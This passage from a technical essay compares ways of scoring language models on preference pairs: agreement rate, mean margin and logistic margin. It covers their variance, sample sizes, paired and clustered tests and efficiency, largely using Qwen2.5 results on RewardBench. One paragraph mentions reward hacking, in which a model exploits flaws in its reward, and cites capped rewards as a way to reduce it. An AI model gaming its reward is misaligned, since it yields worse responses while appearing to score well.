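Beyond about 5τ, the logistic curve is nearly flat, so larger margins barely change the score. This matters most for summed log-likelihoods, whose gaps often run to tens of nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). Li reports a mean margin of 0.35 per token for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For two 100-token responses, that adds up to 35 nats, and with τ = 1 the logistic margin differs from 1 by about one part in 10¹⁵. Margins of 10 and 100 nats give scores that differ by less than 0.0001, so the measure is in effect centred agreement. It also has the same bias towards short responses as summed scores.

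The tester can normalise by length or choose a τ close to the size of a typical margin. In DPO, the constant β sets this scale, because multiplying a gap by β is the same as dividing it by τ = 1/β. With β = 0.1, a gap that has widened by 35 nats since the start of training gives an implicit reward margin of 3.5 and a logistic margin of 0.94, which is high, but the logistic curve is not yet flat there.

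DPO training itself saturates. Each pair's weight in a training update is σ(−d), where d is the implicit reward margin, so a pair with a large positive margin has almost no further influence. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, tracked the accumulated weights of 1,000 pairs while training GPT-2 models. Over 1,000 passes through the data, the top tenth of pairs increased their share of the total weight from about 11% to 40–44%. Similarly, when a logistic margin is used for testing and most pairs are on the flat part of the curve, only the remaining pairs can change the score.

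Saturation can also be useful. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), capping the reward substantially reduced reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit flaws in the reward instead of writing better responses. Sigmoid-shaped rewards worked better when the researchers centred them so that training began on the steep part of the curve. A tester who suspects that the largest margins come from formatting has a similar reason to accept a curve that flattens at the ends.

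### Prompt format and the scale of the margin

Li's theory for the mean margin assumes that all margins lie in a known range, and the number of pairs it requires grows with the square of that range's width. But Li's experiments use unbounded token-normalised margins, so Li estimates their uncertainty by resampling the pairs. The results can't show how much bounding the margins would have changed them.

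They do show how easily the scale can move. Li scored the eight Qwen2.5 models on 5,120 RewardBench pairs twice, once with a plain prompt and once with Qwen's chat template, which adds markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. The larger models gave these results:

| Model | Agreement, plain | Agreement, chat | Mean margin, plain | Mean margin, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.693 | 0.689 | 0.165 | 0.185 |
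| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.723 | 0.772 | 0.267 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.726 | 0.732 | 0.201 | 0.218 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.350 | 0.689 |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the mean margin almost doubles while the agreement rate rises by less than one percentage point. The geometric mean probability of a token in the preferred response rises from 1.4 times to twice that of a token in the rejected response. The model's lead over its untuned counterpart grows from 0.15 to 0.47 in mean margin but stays between 4 and 5 percentage points in agreement rate. For the untuned 3B model, the two measures move in opposite directions, although both changes are small. The chat template affects the tuned models most, presumably because they saw it during training.

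The prompt format also affects agreement rates. When it changes, the rate for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rises by almost five points, from level with the untuned 7B model to clearly ahead of it. Li claims only that tuned models beat their untuned counterparts in both formats, which holds at all four sizes. Outside preference pairs, *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports larger effects. With chat templates, validity scores for screening job applications rise from 0.622 to 0.781 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.287 to 0.576 for Gemma-2-2B.

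The average margin for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could have nearly doubled because most margins roughly doubled or because a minority grew enormously. Either change would leave the agreement rate almost unchanged, and the two averages aren't enough to show which occurred. Averaging the margins after clipping them at several limits could show this, because a few enormous margins would add little once clipped.

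A logistic margin with a fixed τ still depends on scale, since doubling every margin has the same effect as halving τ. In the five-pair example, doubling the margins moves the raw mean from −0.26 to −0.52, but the logistic mean at τ = 1 from −0.08 to −0.06. The fifth pair was already near the flat part of the curve, so it loses less from the doubling than the positive margins together gain.

Setting τ to each model's median absolute margin would cancel any uniform change of scale, even one that reflected a real change in the model. If a model's margins doubled on every pair, its score would stay the same. Using a single τ for all the models, taken from one reference model and one prompt format, keeps such changes visible, but then a change of prompt format can look like a change in the model.

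## How sampling variance differs, and how many pairs are needed

A second sample of pairs from the same population would give slightly different values for every measure. For K independent pairs, the variances of the estimates are

| Measure | Variance |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | A(1 − A) / K |
| Centred agreement | (1 − m²) / K |
| Mean margin | σ² / K |

where σ is the standard deviation of the margins across pairs. The standard error is the square root of the variance. The second row is four times the first, since centring doubles the standard error and 4A(1 − A) = 1 − m².

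All three variances are proportional to 1/K, so halving a standard error takes four times as many pairs. The variance of the agreement rate depends only on A and K and can't exceed 1/(4K), so a tester can choose K before scoring anything. For the mean margin, the tester has to estimate σ from data, and σ can be arbitrarily large if the margins are unbounded.

In the five-pair example, the mean of −0.26 has an estimated standard error of 0.44, and the fifth pair accounts for 77% of the squared deviations used to compute that error. If that pair's margin were −200, the mean would be −39.9 and its standard error 40.0, which is too imprecise for the tester to conclude anything from the mean.

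### Lower variance is not the same as higher precision

Bounding the margins puts a ceiling on σ. Let X be any score between −1 and 1 with mean μ, and let E stand for the average over the population. X² is never more than 1, so its average isn't either, and

Var(X) = E[X²] − μ² ≤ 1 − μ²

The two sides are equal only if X² is always 1, meaning every score is −1 or +1. Centred agreement scores pairs this way, so its variance per pair is 1 − m², the highest possible for its mean. A bounded margin with the same mean has a lower variance if any of its scores fall between −1 and +1.

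By the same argument, scores between 0 and 1 with mean s have a variance of at most s(1 − s). Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used this maximum as the variance for all its scores, including fractional ones, which tends to make the error bars too wide. Putting a mean logistic margin into the formula for centred agreement would be the same mistake.

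How easy it is to detect a difference between models depends on the size of that difference relative to its standard error. Dividing every score by ten cuts the variance by a factor of 100, but it also makes the differences between models ten times smaller, so they are no easier to detect. Squashing margins into a fixed range has some of the same effect, so lower variance alone doesn't show that bounded margins are more precise than counts.

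In an example from Miller, a model answers true/false questions, and its probability for the correct answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The mean probability is 2/3 and the variance is 1/27. If the tester rounds each probability to 0 or 1, recording only whether the correct answer was the more probable one, the mean rises to 3/4 and the variance to 3/16, about five times as much. But the mean's distance from chance also grows, from 0.17 to 0.25. That distance is 0.87 standard deviations for the probabilities and 0.58 for the rounded scores, so rounding multiplies the number of questions needed to detect a difference from chance by only 2.25.

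The bounded margin can also require more pairs than agreement. Suppose a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, and its bounded margins have a size of 0.1 on half the pairs and 0.9 on the other half, whether or not the ranking is right. The mean bounded margin is 0.2 with a variance of 0.37 per pair, and centred agreement has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.84. Although the bounded margin has less than half the variance, its mean is only 0.33 standard deviations above zero, against 0.44 for centred agreement, so the tester would need about 76% more pairs to detect the same preference. Margin size only adds noise here because it is unrelated to correctness, unlike in Miller's example, where the model's errors all had small margins.

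### Sample sizes from Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error of an average of independent, bounded scores, whatever their distribution. If Â is the agreement rate on K pairs and A is the rate in the population,

P(|Â − A| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Kε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for K gives a sufficient number of pairs:

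K ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Li calculates this for 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The table compares the results with the normal approximation, which assumes the estimate is normally distributed and puts the 95% limits 1.96 standard errors either side of it.

| Error in A | Hoeffding | Normal, A = 0.5 | Normal, A = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 97 | 78 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 385 | 310 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 2,401 | 1,937 |

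For margins that lie in a range of width R, the requirement becomes

K ≥ R² log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

so it grows with the square of the range. Margins between −1 and 1 have a range of 2, and an error of 0.1 takes 738 pairs. Centred agreement has the same range and needs the same number, since an error of 0.1 in m is an error of 0.05 in A. If the tester clips at ±3 instead, an error of 0.1 takes 6,640 pairs.

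If the tester states the error as a fraction of the range, the range cancels, so an error of 5% of the range always takes 738 pairs. This makes scoring rules easier to compare, but the allowed error can be very large relative to the margins being measured. With margins clipped at ±3, 5% of the range is 0.3, and Li's eight Qwen2.5 models have mean margins of only 0.09 to 0.35.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, so it has to allow for the worst case. For 720 agreements in 1,000 pairs, it gives 0.72 ± 0.043, while the normal approximation gives 0.72 ± 0.028. The wider interval comes with a guarantee that holds for any number of independent pairs, whereas the normal approximation becomes unreliable when there are few pairs.

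Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured this by simulating benchmark results for models whose true accuracy they knew. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation.) With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The failure is clearest at extreme scores. If a model ranks 20 out of 20 pairs correctly, the estimated variance is zero, so the normal interval has no width.

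Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval (an adjusted formula for proportions) or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior. For 20 out of 20, both run from about 84% to 100%. Both are designed for outcomes with two values, so they suit the agreement rate but not a mean margin.

The small-sample problem also affects subset scores on large benchmarks. The 5,120 RewardBench pairs that Li uses fall into 23 subsets, which average about 220 pairs each. At 72% agreement, 220 pairs give an interval of about ±6 percentage points, so a five-point gap between two subsets of that size could easily be noise.

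### What resampling adds

The bootstrap estimates a standard error without a formula. The tester draws K pairs at random with replacement from the K available, recalculates the measure, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results approximates the spread across fresh samples from the population.

Li bootstrapped the agreement rate for all eight models at K = 5,120. The half-widths of the 95% intervals ranged from 0.0116 to 0.0134, well below the Hoeffding radius of 0.0190. The variance formula gives nearly the same half-widths. For the model with the lowest agreement rate it gives 0.0133, compared with 0.0134 from the bootstrap, and for the model with the highest it gives 0.0115, compared with 0.0116. The bootstrap therefore adds little for a plain average of independent scores, and Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

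For the mean margin, the half-widths ranged from 0.0194 to 0.0299 log-likelihood per token. These are larger, but the units differ, so the mean margin isn't necessarily less precise.

Li doesn't report σ, the standard deviation of the margins, but working backwards from the half-widths gives roughly 0.7 to 1.1 per pair, several times the mean margin. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 1.0. If the margins followed a normal distribution, about 64% would be positive, but Li found 77%. Most margins are therefore probably quite small, with a minority of very large ones responsible for much of the spread. Rare tokens and layout could be the cause of these large margins.

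Li also plots how the intervals narrow as K grows, but the method makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Li repeatedly draws K distinct pairs from the 5,120. This hardly matters at K = 50, but at K = 2,000 each draw contains 39% of the pairs, so the draws overlap heavily and give similar results. At K = 5,120, every draw would be the same set and the interval would have no width.

Survey statisticians account for this overlap by multiplying the standard error by √(1 − K/N), where N is the number of pairs available. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at K = 2,000, the variance formula gives a full interval width of 0.037. The correction factor is 0.78 and reduces the width to 0.029, not far from the 0.0265 that Li reports. The narrower figure describes how closely 2,000 pairs match this particular set of 5,120. A tester who wants to know about the wider population needs the 0.037. (Li's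 bootstrap at the full size draws with replacement and doesn't have this problem.)

Finite-population corrections can matter a good deal in planning. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used earlier results to predict how much the spread of a benchmark score would grow when its problems came from fewer sources. With the corrections, the predictions were within a few percent for most designs, but they were 13 to 35% off without them.

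### Two models on the same pairs

Most testers want to know whether one model is better than another, and for this they should use the same pairs for both. Suppose the first model ranks 720 of 1,000 pairs correctly and the second 750. If the two models had been tested on separate samples, the variances would add up, and the standard error of the difference would be

√[(0.72 × 0.28 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 1,000] = 0.0197

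The difference of 0.03 is then 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence.

With the same pairs, the tester can also see where the models disagree. Suppose both are right on 670 pairs and both wrong on 200. The second model alone is right on 80 and the first alone on 50. The 870 pairs with the same outcome cancel out of the difference, and only the 130 discordant pairs remain. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares that only the first or only the second model ranks correctly, the variance of the difference is

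[q₁ + q₂ − (q₁ − q₂)²] / K = (0.13 − 0.0009) / 1,000

The paired analysis has a standard error of 0.0114, so the same difference is 2.6 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap this large in either direction slightly less than 1% of the time, compared with about 13% for the unpaired analysis. To reach the same precision with separate samples, the tester would need about 3,000 pairs for each model.

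Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that this calculation, the bootstrap and the sign test give essentially the same answer. The sign test asks how often 130 fair coin tosses would split as unevenly as 80 to 50, and a good approximation is

(80 − 50) / √(80 + 50) = 2.63

The gain depends on how much the models' errors overlap. If the errors were independent, about 390 of the 1,000 pairs would be discordant, and the paired standard error would equal the unpaired one. In practice, language models tend to make errors on the same questions.

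Pairing also works for margins. The tester subtracts one model's margin from the other's on each pair and takes the standard error of the mean difference. If both sets of margins have standard deviation σ and correlation r, the variance of the mean difference over K pairs is 2σ²(1 − r)/K. Compared with uncorrelated margins, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it by 90%.

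Miller gives a formula for planning such a comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about

K = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the paired difference on a single item. In the example above v is 0.129, so detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,130 pairs, or about 3,400 per model without pairing. Miller's own example has v = 1/9 and arrives at 969 questions. (Miller derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between two uniformly distributed scores, but that correlation gives 1/12 and about 730 questions.)

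Pair scoring also avoids the noise that arises when a model's written answers vary from one attempt to the next. The likelihood or reward of a fixed text is the same on every run, apart from small numerical differences. Wang found that variation between generated answers usually contributes more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison needs a difference of 11 percentage points to be significant when unpaired and 8 when paired. Averaging over many attempts lowers the paired figure to between 2 and 4 points. Scoring fixed responses doesn't require these extra attempts, but the scores still fluctuate between training checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures that noise separately.

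### Pairs that share a prompt

All the formulas so far assume independent pairs. Preference datasets often break this assumption by taking several pairs from one prompt. Haldar and colleagues, for example, collected five responses per prompt, which make ten pairs. A single error in how a model interprets a prompt may cause it to misrank most of that prompt's pairs.

If each prompt contributes n pairs and the scores of two pairs from the same prompt have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

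1 + (n − 1)ρ

For 1,000 pairs from 100 prompts with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The data are then equivalent to about 360 independent pairs, and the interval for 72% agreement widens from ±0.028 to ±0.047. If ρ were 1, each prompt would count as a single observation.

The correlation between pairs that share a response may differ for the two measures. Each response appears in four of the ten pairs, so if a rare token lowers one response's score by 0.67, four margins shift by that amount. The agreement rate changes only if the order of a pair flips. Sharing responses could therefore reduce the precision of the mean margin more than that of the agreement rate, but the tester would have to check this on the data.

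Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which don't require a separate estimate of ρ. The tester subtracts the overall mean from each score, adds up these deviations within each prompt, squares the totals and sums the squares over all prompts. Dividing the square root of that sum by K gives the standard error. The same method works for agreement, margins, and the differences between two models. On results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.10 times as large as unclustered ones on one reading-comprehension benchmark, 3.05 times as large on another, and 1.88 times as large on a mathematics benchmark that repeats each question in several languages.

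The bootstrap needs the same change. For preference data, the tester would resample whole prompts with all their pairs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

Neither method works well with few clusters. Qiu tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. For a small Qwen model, the score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, intervals that assumed independence contained the true score only 51% of the time. A bootstrap over whole templates raised this to 85%, still short of 95%. On coding tasks from a single software repository, a bootstrap over repositories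 never contained the true score, since there was only one repository to resample.

To correct for this, Qiu estimates ρ from other data and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the GSM-Symbolic designs with repeated templates. Adding pairs from the same sources helps little. With Qiu's estimate of ρ = 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. For a fixed budget, 1,000 prompts with one pair each are therefore better than 100 prompts with ten, provided the prompts come from the intended population.

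When a language model supplies the reference labels, every pair also shares the same judge and the same instructions to that judge. More pairs don't average out the judge's biases, so the interval keeps narrowing around a value that another judge might not reproduce. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored choices such as the judge and its instructions were 53 to 70% too small in two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of model responses, the uncorrected 95% intervals missed the true value more often as the sample grew. Using several judges and several wordings of the instructions would reduce this error.

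## Which measure detects a difference sooner

Neither measure is more sensitive in general, where sensitivity is the size of a difference divided by its standard error. The more sensitive measure needs fewer pairs to establish the same difference. In Li's experiment, the agreement rate is more sensitive to differences in model size, while the mean margin is more sensitive to the effect of instruction tuning.

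### Eight models on RewardBench

Li tested eight Qwen2.5 models on RewardBench, with a base model and an instruct model (the base model after further training to follow instructions) at each of four sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The results below use the plain prompt, which gives both types the same input.

The table gives both measures with the half-widths of their 95% bootstrap intervals. The last two columns give each model's distance from chance in standard errors. Li doesn't calculate these distances, but they can be calculated from the intervals, since each half-width is 1.96 standard errors.

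| Model | Agreement rate | Mean margin | Sensitivity, agreement | Sensitivity, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.615 ± 0.013 | 0.094 ± 0.023 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.5B-Instruct | 0.625 ± 0.013 | 0.118 ± 0.024 | 19 | 10 |
| 1.5B | 0.665 ± 0.013 | 0.139 ± 0.021 | 26 | 13 |
| 1.5B-Instruct | 0.672 ± 0.013 | 0.159 ± 0.024 | 25 | 13 |
| 3B | 0.693 ± 0.013 | 0.165 ± 0.020 | 30 | 16 |
| 3B-Instruct | 0.723 ± 0.012 | 0.267 ± 0.030 | 38 | 17 |
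| 7B | 0.726 ± 0.012 | 0.201 ± 0.019 | 36 | 20 |
| 7B-Instruct | 0.771 ± 0.012 | 0.350 ± 0.027 | 46 | 25 |

Both measures rise with model size and with tuning, as Li expected.

For all eight models, agreement is about twice as many standard errors above chance as the mean margin is, so the mean margin would need three to five times as many pairs to be equally far above it. This makes no practical difference with 5,120 pairs, because every model is far above chance on both measures. It would matter with 100 pairs, where the 0.5B base model would be about 2.3 standard errors above chance on agreement, which is significant at the usual 5% level, but only 1.1 on the mean margin.

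### Size and instruction tuning

The same intervals give sensitivities for differences between models:

| Comparison | Change in agreement | Change in margin | Sensitivity, agreement | Sensitivity, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 1.5B, base | +0.050 | +0.044 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 1.5B to 3B, base | +0.028 | +0.026 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 3B to 7B, base | +0.033 | +0.036 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.5B to 7B, base | +0.111 | +0.106 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
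| 0.5B, base to instruct | +0.010 | +0.023 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.5B, base to instruct | +0.006 | +0.020 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 3B, base to instruct | +0.030 | +0.102 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 7B, base to instruct | +0.044 | +0.150 | 5.1 | 8.7 |

Agreement is more sensitive than the mean margin in all four comparisons of size and less sensitive in all four comparisons of tuning. Li writes that the margin shows "an even stronger separation" and gives the two 7B models as the example. That is true of those two models, but it wouldn't be true of a comparison between the 0.5B and 7B base models.

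Li is cautious about the effect of tuning at 0.5B and 1.5B because the intervals overlap. The sensitivities support this caution, since none reaches 1.96. However, requiring that intervals not overlap is too strict a test. The margin intervals of the 3B and 7B base models overlap slightly, yet their means are 2.5 standard errors apart.

The two measures give the most different results for 3B-Instruct and the 7B base model. The models' agreement rates are 0.723 and 0.726, only 0.3 standard errors apart, but their mean margins are 0.267 and 0.201, a difference of 3.6 standard errors. A tester who reported only agreement would call the models equal and miss the smaller model's clear lead on the margin.

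All these figures treat the models as if Li had tested them on separate samples. A paired analysis would be more precise, but it requires the scores on each response pair. It could also change which measure is more sensitive. Suppose two models' margins are normally distributed around a point near zero and have a correlation of 0.9. The correlation between their signs is then (2/π) arcsin(0.9), or 0.71, so pairing would cut the variance of a difference by 90% for the mean margin but by 71% for agreement. Under these assumptions, when comparing the 0.5B and 7B base models, the sensitivities of 12 for agreement and 7 for the mean margin would both become about 22. Li's margins aren't normal, so these numbers are only illustrative, but agreement's lead in the size comparisons is less secure than the margin's lead in the tuning comparisons.

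### What the spread of the margins implies

The margins of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct don't fit a normal distribution, and neither do those of the other seven models. For normal margins with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agreement rate would be

A = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For the 7B base model, with a μ of 0.20 and a σ of about 0.71, this predicts 0.61 against the observed 0.73. Across the eight models, the prediction is too low by 7 to 13 percentage points.

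The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. With the same mean and spread, it predicts an agreement rate of 0.665 for the 7B base model, which is still too low. So the real margins must be even more concentrated near zero, or lopsided, or come from a mixture of different kinds of pairs.

Li's subset results make a mixture plausible. Li calculated agreement separately for each of RewardBench's 23 subsets and displayed the results in radar charts, grouped by family. Models tend to have high agreement on the coding subsets and lower agreement on the adversarial, refusal and safety subsets.

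The two programs in a coding pair can share nearly all their tokens, like the minimal pairs used in grammar research. The average difference per token is then small, even if the model ranks the pair correctly. The refusal and the harmful answer in a safety pair share almost no text, so the margin can be large in either direction. Coding pairs would therefore contribute many small positive margins, and safety pairs would account for much of the spread in margins.

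Such a mixture could produce both patterns in the comparisons. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are coding pairs with margins of +0.02 or −0.02, and a larger model ranks 95% of them correctly, compared with 80% for a smaller one. The overall agreement rate rises by 3 percentage points, but the mean margin rises by only 0.0012. Suppose another tenth of the pairs compare a refusal with a harmful answer, and the base model already ranks them correctly with a margin of 0.5. If tuning raises that margin to 1.5, the mean margin rises by 0.10 and the agreement rate doesn't change. With standard errors like those in Li's comparisons, only the agreement rate would show the change in coding, and only the mean margin would show the change in refusals.

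This explanation is an inference, because Li breaks down only the agreement rate by subset. Mean margins for the same 23 subsets would test it.

### The relative efficiency of counting and averaging

Statisticians compared counting signs with averaging values long before language models existed. With enough data, any reasonable test will detect any fixed difference, so they compare tests on differences that shrink as the sample grows. *Asymptotic testing* (Duchi, 2021) defines the relative efficiency of two tests as the ratio of the sample sizes they need to detect such a difference equally reliably.

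Suppose the margins have a symmetric distribution around zero with density f, and a small improvement shifts every margin up by θ. The mean margin rises by θ, and the standard deviation per pair is σ, so its sensitivity per pair is θ/σ. Centred agreement rises from 0 to about 2f(0)θ, because the pairs that change sign are those that were within θ of zero. Its standard deviation at chance is 1. The ratio of the two sensitivities is 2σf(0), and since the number of pairs needed depends on the square of the sensitivity,

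efficiency of agreement relative to the mean margin = 4σ²f(0)²

Agreement detects a difference sooner when many margins are close to zero, because a small shift then reverses many rankings. The mean margin is slower to detect one when the margins vary widely, because a few large margins add noise.

For a normal distribution, f(0) is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the efficiency is 2/π, or about 0.64. A tester who counts agreements needs about 1,570 pairs to match one who averages the margins of 1,000 pairs. *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022) derives the same figure for tests that measure evidence by e-values, which are roughly the winnings from a bet against the hypothesis of no difference. It concludes that the sign test "wastes every third observation" when the data are normal.

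The Laplace distribution has the density e^(−|d|/b)/(2b), so f(0) is 1/(2b) and σ² is 2b². The efficiency is then 2, so averaging needs twice as many pairs as the agreement rate does.

*The Efficiency of Some Distribution-Free Tests* (Noether, 1958) reports that the efficiency has no upper limit, and that among distributions with a single peak it is lowest for the uniform distribution, where the formula gives 1/3. A little contamination can reverse the result for normal margins. If 95% of margins are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 5% are normal with a standard deviation of 10, the efficiency rises from 0.64 to about 3.5. An odd token or layout in one pair out of twenty could have this effect.

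Li's 0.5B base model is the closest to chance, so the formula should suit it best. The squared ratio of its two sensitivities is 4.4, more than twice the Laplace value. This is further evidence of many small margins and a few very large ones, although the formula assumes symmetric margins and the real ones may be lopsided.

A measure's low efficiency matters mainly when planning how many pairs to collect. Noether points out that once the data are in, the gap in power between the measures matters instead, and it is often small. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose the margins are normal and a difference is large enough for the mean margin to detect it 80% of the time. Agreement would detect it about 61% of the time, a substantial loss. But if the difference is five standard errors of the mean margin, the mean margin would detect it 99.9% of the time and agreement about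 98%, so the choice hardly matters.

### The best statistic for each distribution

For small shifts, the shape of the distribution determines which statistic is best. The ratio of the data's probability with a shift to its probability without one gives the most powerful test of one against the other. Lauritzen (2004), in *Locally most powerful and other large sample tests*, shows that for a small shift the logarithm of this ratio is approximately the shift times a quantity called the score. Ranking possible datasets by their score is then almost the same as ranking them by the ratio, so the score gives the most powerful test for small shifts. For independent margins, the total score is the sum over pairs of

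s(d) = −f′(d)/f(d)

which is minus the slope of log f at each margin.

For normal margins, log f is −d²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so s(d) is d/σ². Summing s(d) over the pairs gives a multiple of the mean margin. For Laplace margins, log f is −|d|/b plus a constant, so s(d) is +1/b for every positive margin and −1/b for every negative one. The sum is a multiple of centred agreement.

The logistic distribution is between the two. Its density is e^(−d/s)/[s(1 + e^(−d/s))²], where s sets the scale, and differentiating the logarithm gives

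s(d) = (1/s) tanh(d/2s)

This is the logistic margin with τ = s, divided by a constant. The Python library SciPy lists the variance of the logistic distribution as π²/3 when s is 1, so the best τ is about 0.55 times the standard deviation of the margins. Here, agreement is π²/12, or about 0.82, times as efficient as the mean margin.

The hyperbolic secant distribution, with density 1/(π cosh d), also leads to a bounded margin. *Statistical Properties of the log-cosh Loss Function Used in Machine Learning* (2022) shows that the best estimate of its centre is the value θ at which tanh(d − θ) sums to zero over the data, so its score is tanh(d). This is a logistic margin with a smaller τ, about 0.32 standard deviations. Counting and averaging have exactly the same efficiency for this distribution. Statisticians also use this curve in robust methods, without assuming either distribution. RDocumentation,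 a reference site for the R language, describes an estimator that uses it to limit the influence of outliers when finding the centre of a sample.

The table below compares the three measures with the best statistic for each distribution. An efficiency of 0.5 means the measure needs twice as many pairs as the best statistic. The logistic margin uses τ = 0.55σ throughout.

| Distribution of margins | Mean margin | Logistic margin | Agreement rate |
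|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Logistic | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Hyperbolic secant | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Laplace | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The logistic margin is never the worst of the three measures and loses little efficiency for the first three distributions, so it is a reasonable choice when the tester doesn't know the distribution's shape in advance. For Laplace margins, a smaller τ would bring the logistic margin closer to the agreement rate and improve its efficiency.

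Clipping has similar advantages. In *Bahadur Efficiency and Robustness of Studentized Score Tests*, He and Shao (1996) found that tests based on clipped values compare well with the best test for logistic, normal and t-distributed data, and outperform it for moderate to large shifts. They also suggest estimating scale by the median distance from the median, which outliers barely affect. This would be a better guide than σ for choosing a clipping limit or τ, since a few enormous margins can inflate σ.

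He and Shao's work also clarifies the effect of a single enormous margin. When a tester divides a mean by its standard error, an outlier enlarges both, so it can hide a real difference but can't make the result arbitrarily significant. In the earlier example with a margin of −200, the mean is about one standard error below zero, and it would still be there if the margin were −2,000. To protect the test's power as well, the tester must bound the margins.

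### Differences that are not small shifts

The efficiencies above describe small shifts away from chance. Agreement has less to offer when models are already far above it, because fewer of their margins are close enough to zero to change sign. For Laplace margins, the efficiency of agreement for detecting a small shift between two models with agreement rate A is

2(1 − A)/A

For Laplace margins, the efficiency of the agreement rate A relative to the mean margin is 2 at chance, but it falls to 1 when A is 2/3 and to 0.22 when A is 0.9. For normal margins, it falls from 0.64 at chance to 0.34 when A is 0.9. Two strong models can therefore be hard to separate by counting agreements, even if the Laplace distribution fits their margins well.

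Counting also gives no stronger evidence for a larger shift once the model ranks every pair correctly. The probability of ranking 20 out of 20 pairs correctly by chance is about one in a million, whether the margins are 0.1 or 10. He and Shao show that for Laplace data, the evidence from counting can grow only so fast with the number of observations, while the limit for the best possible test keeps rising with the size of the shift.

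A more serious limitation is that models' margins can differ in spread or shape, not only by a shift in the mean. Li's intervals imply that among base models σ falls from 0.84 at 0.5B to 0.71 at 7B, while the mean margin doubles. Tuning instead raises σ, from 0.73 to 1.09 at 3B and from 0.71 to 1.00 at 7B.

Part of the margin's sensitivity to tuning therefore comes from a change of scale. If tuning had only stretched every margin of the 7B base model by 41%, the mean would have risen from 0.20 to 0.28 without changing any rankings. This increase is more than half of the rise to 0.35 that Li observed. A real change in how strongly the model separates responses could cause such a stretch, but so could a general sharpening of its probabilities. Changing to the chat template had a similarly large effect on the scale.

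The same problem affects the comparison between 3B-Instruct and the 7B base model. The mean margin of 3B-Instruct is a third larger, but its spread is 54% larger. Dividing each mean by its spread gives 0.24 for 3B-Instruct and 0.28 for the 7B base model, so the 7B model is ahead. The raw margin detects a difference between the two models that the agreement rate misses, but at least part of that difference is scale, so it isn't enough to conclude that 3B-Instruct follows the reference more closely.

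## What each measure shows as a model is trained

During training, continuous scores on a fixed set of pairs are usually steadier than counts from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next. The best evidence for this comes from scores that ignore the rejected response, and the evidence is weaker for margins between two responses. DPO training can also widen these margins steadily without correcting most wrong rankings.

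### Noise between checkpoints

Collecting more pairs reduces sampling error, which comes from the choice of pairs, but may not reduce checkpoint noise, which comes from the model. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models.

Noise here means the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores. It can be calculated from a single training run. Twenty models were also trained to measure how much scores vary with the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Both kinds of variation correlated strongly with checkpoint noise (R² of 0.82 and 0.86), so checkpoint noise is a fair substitute for repeating the whole run.

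Their signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the group's mean. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

[(highest − lowest) / mean over models] / [standard deviation over checkpoints / mean over checkpoints]

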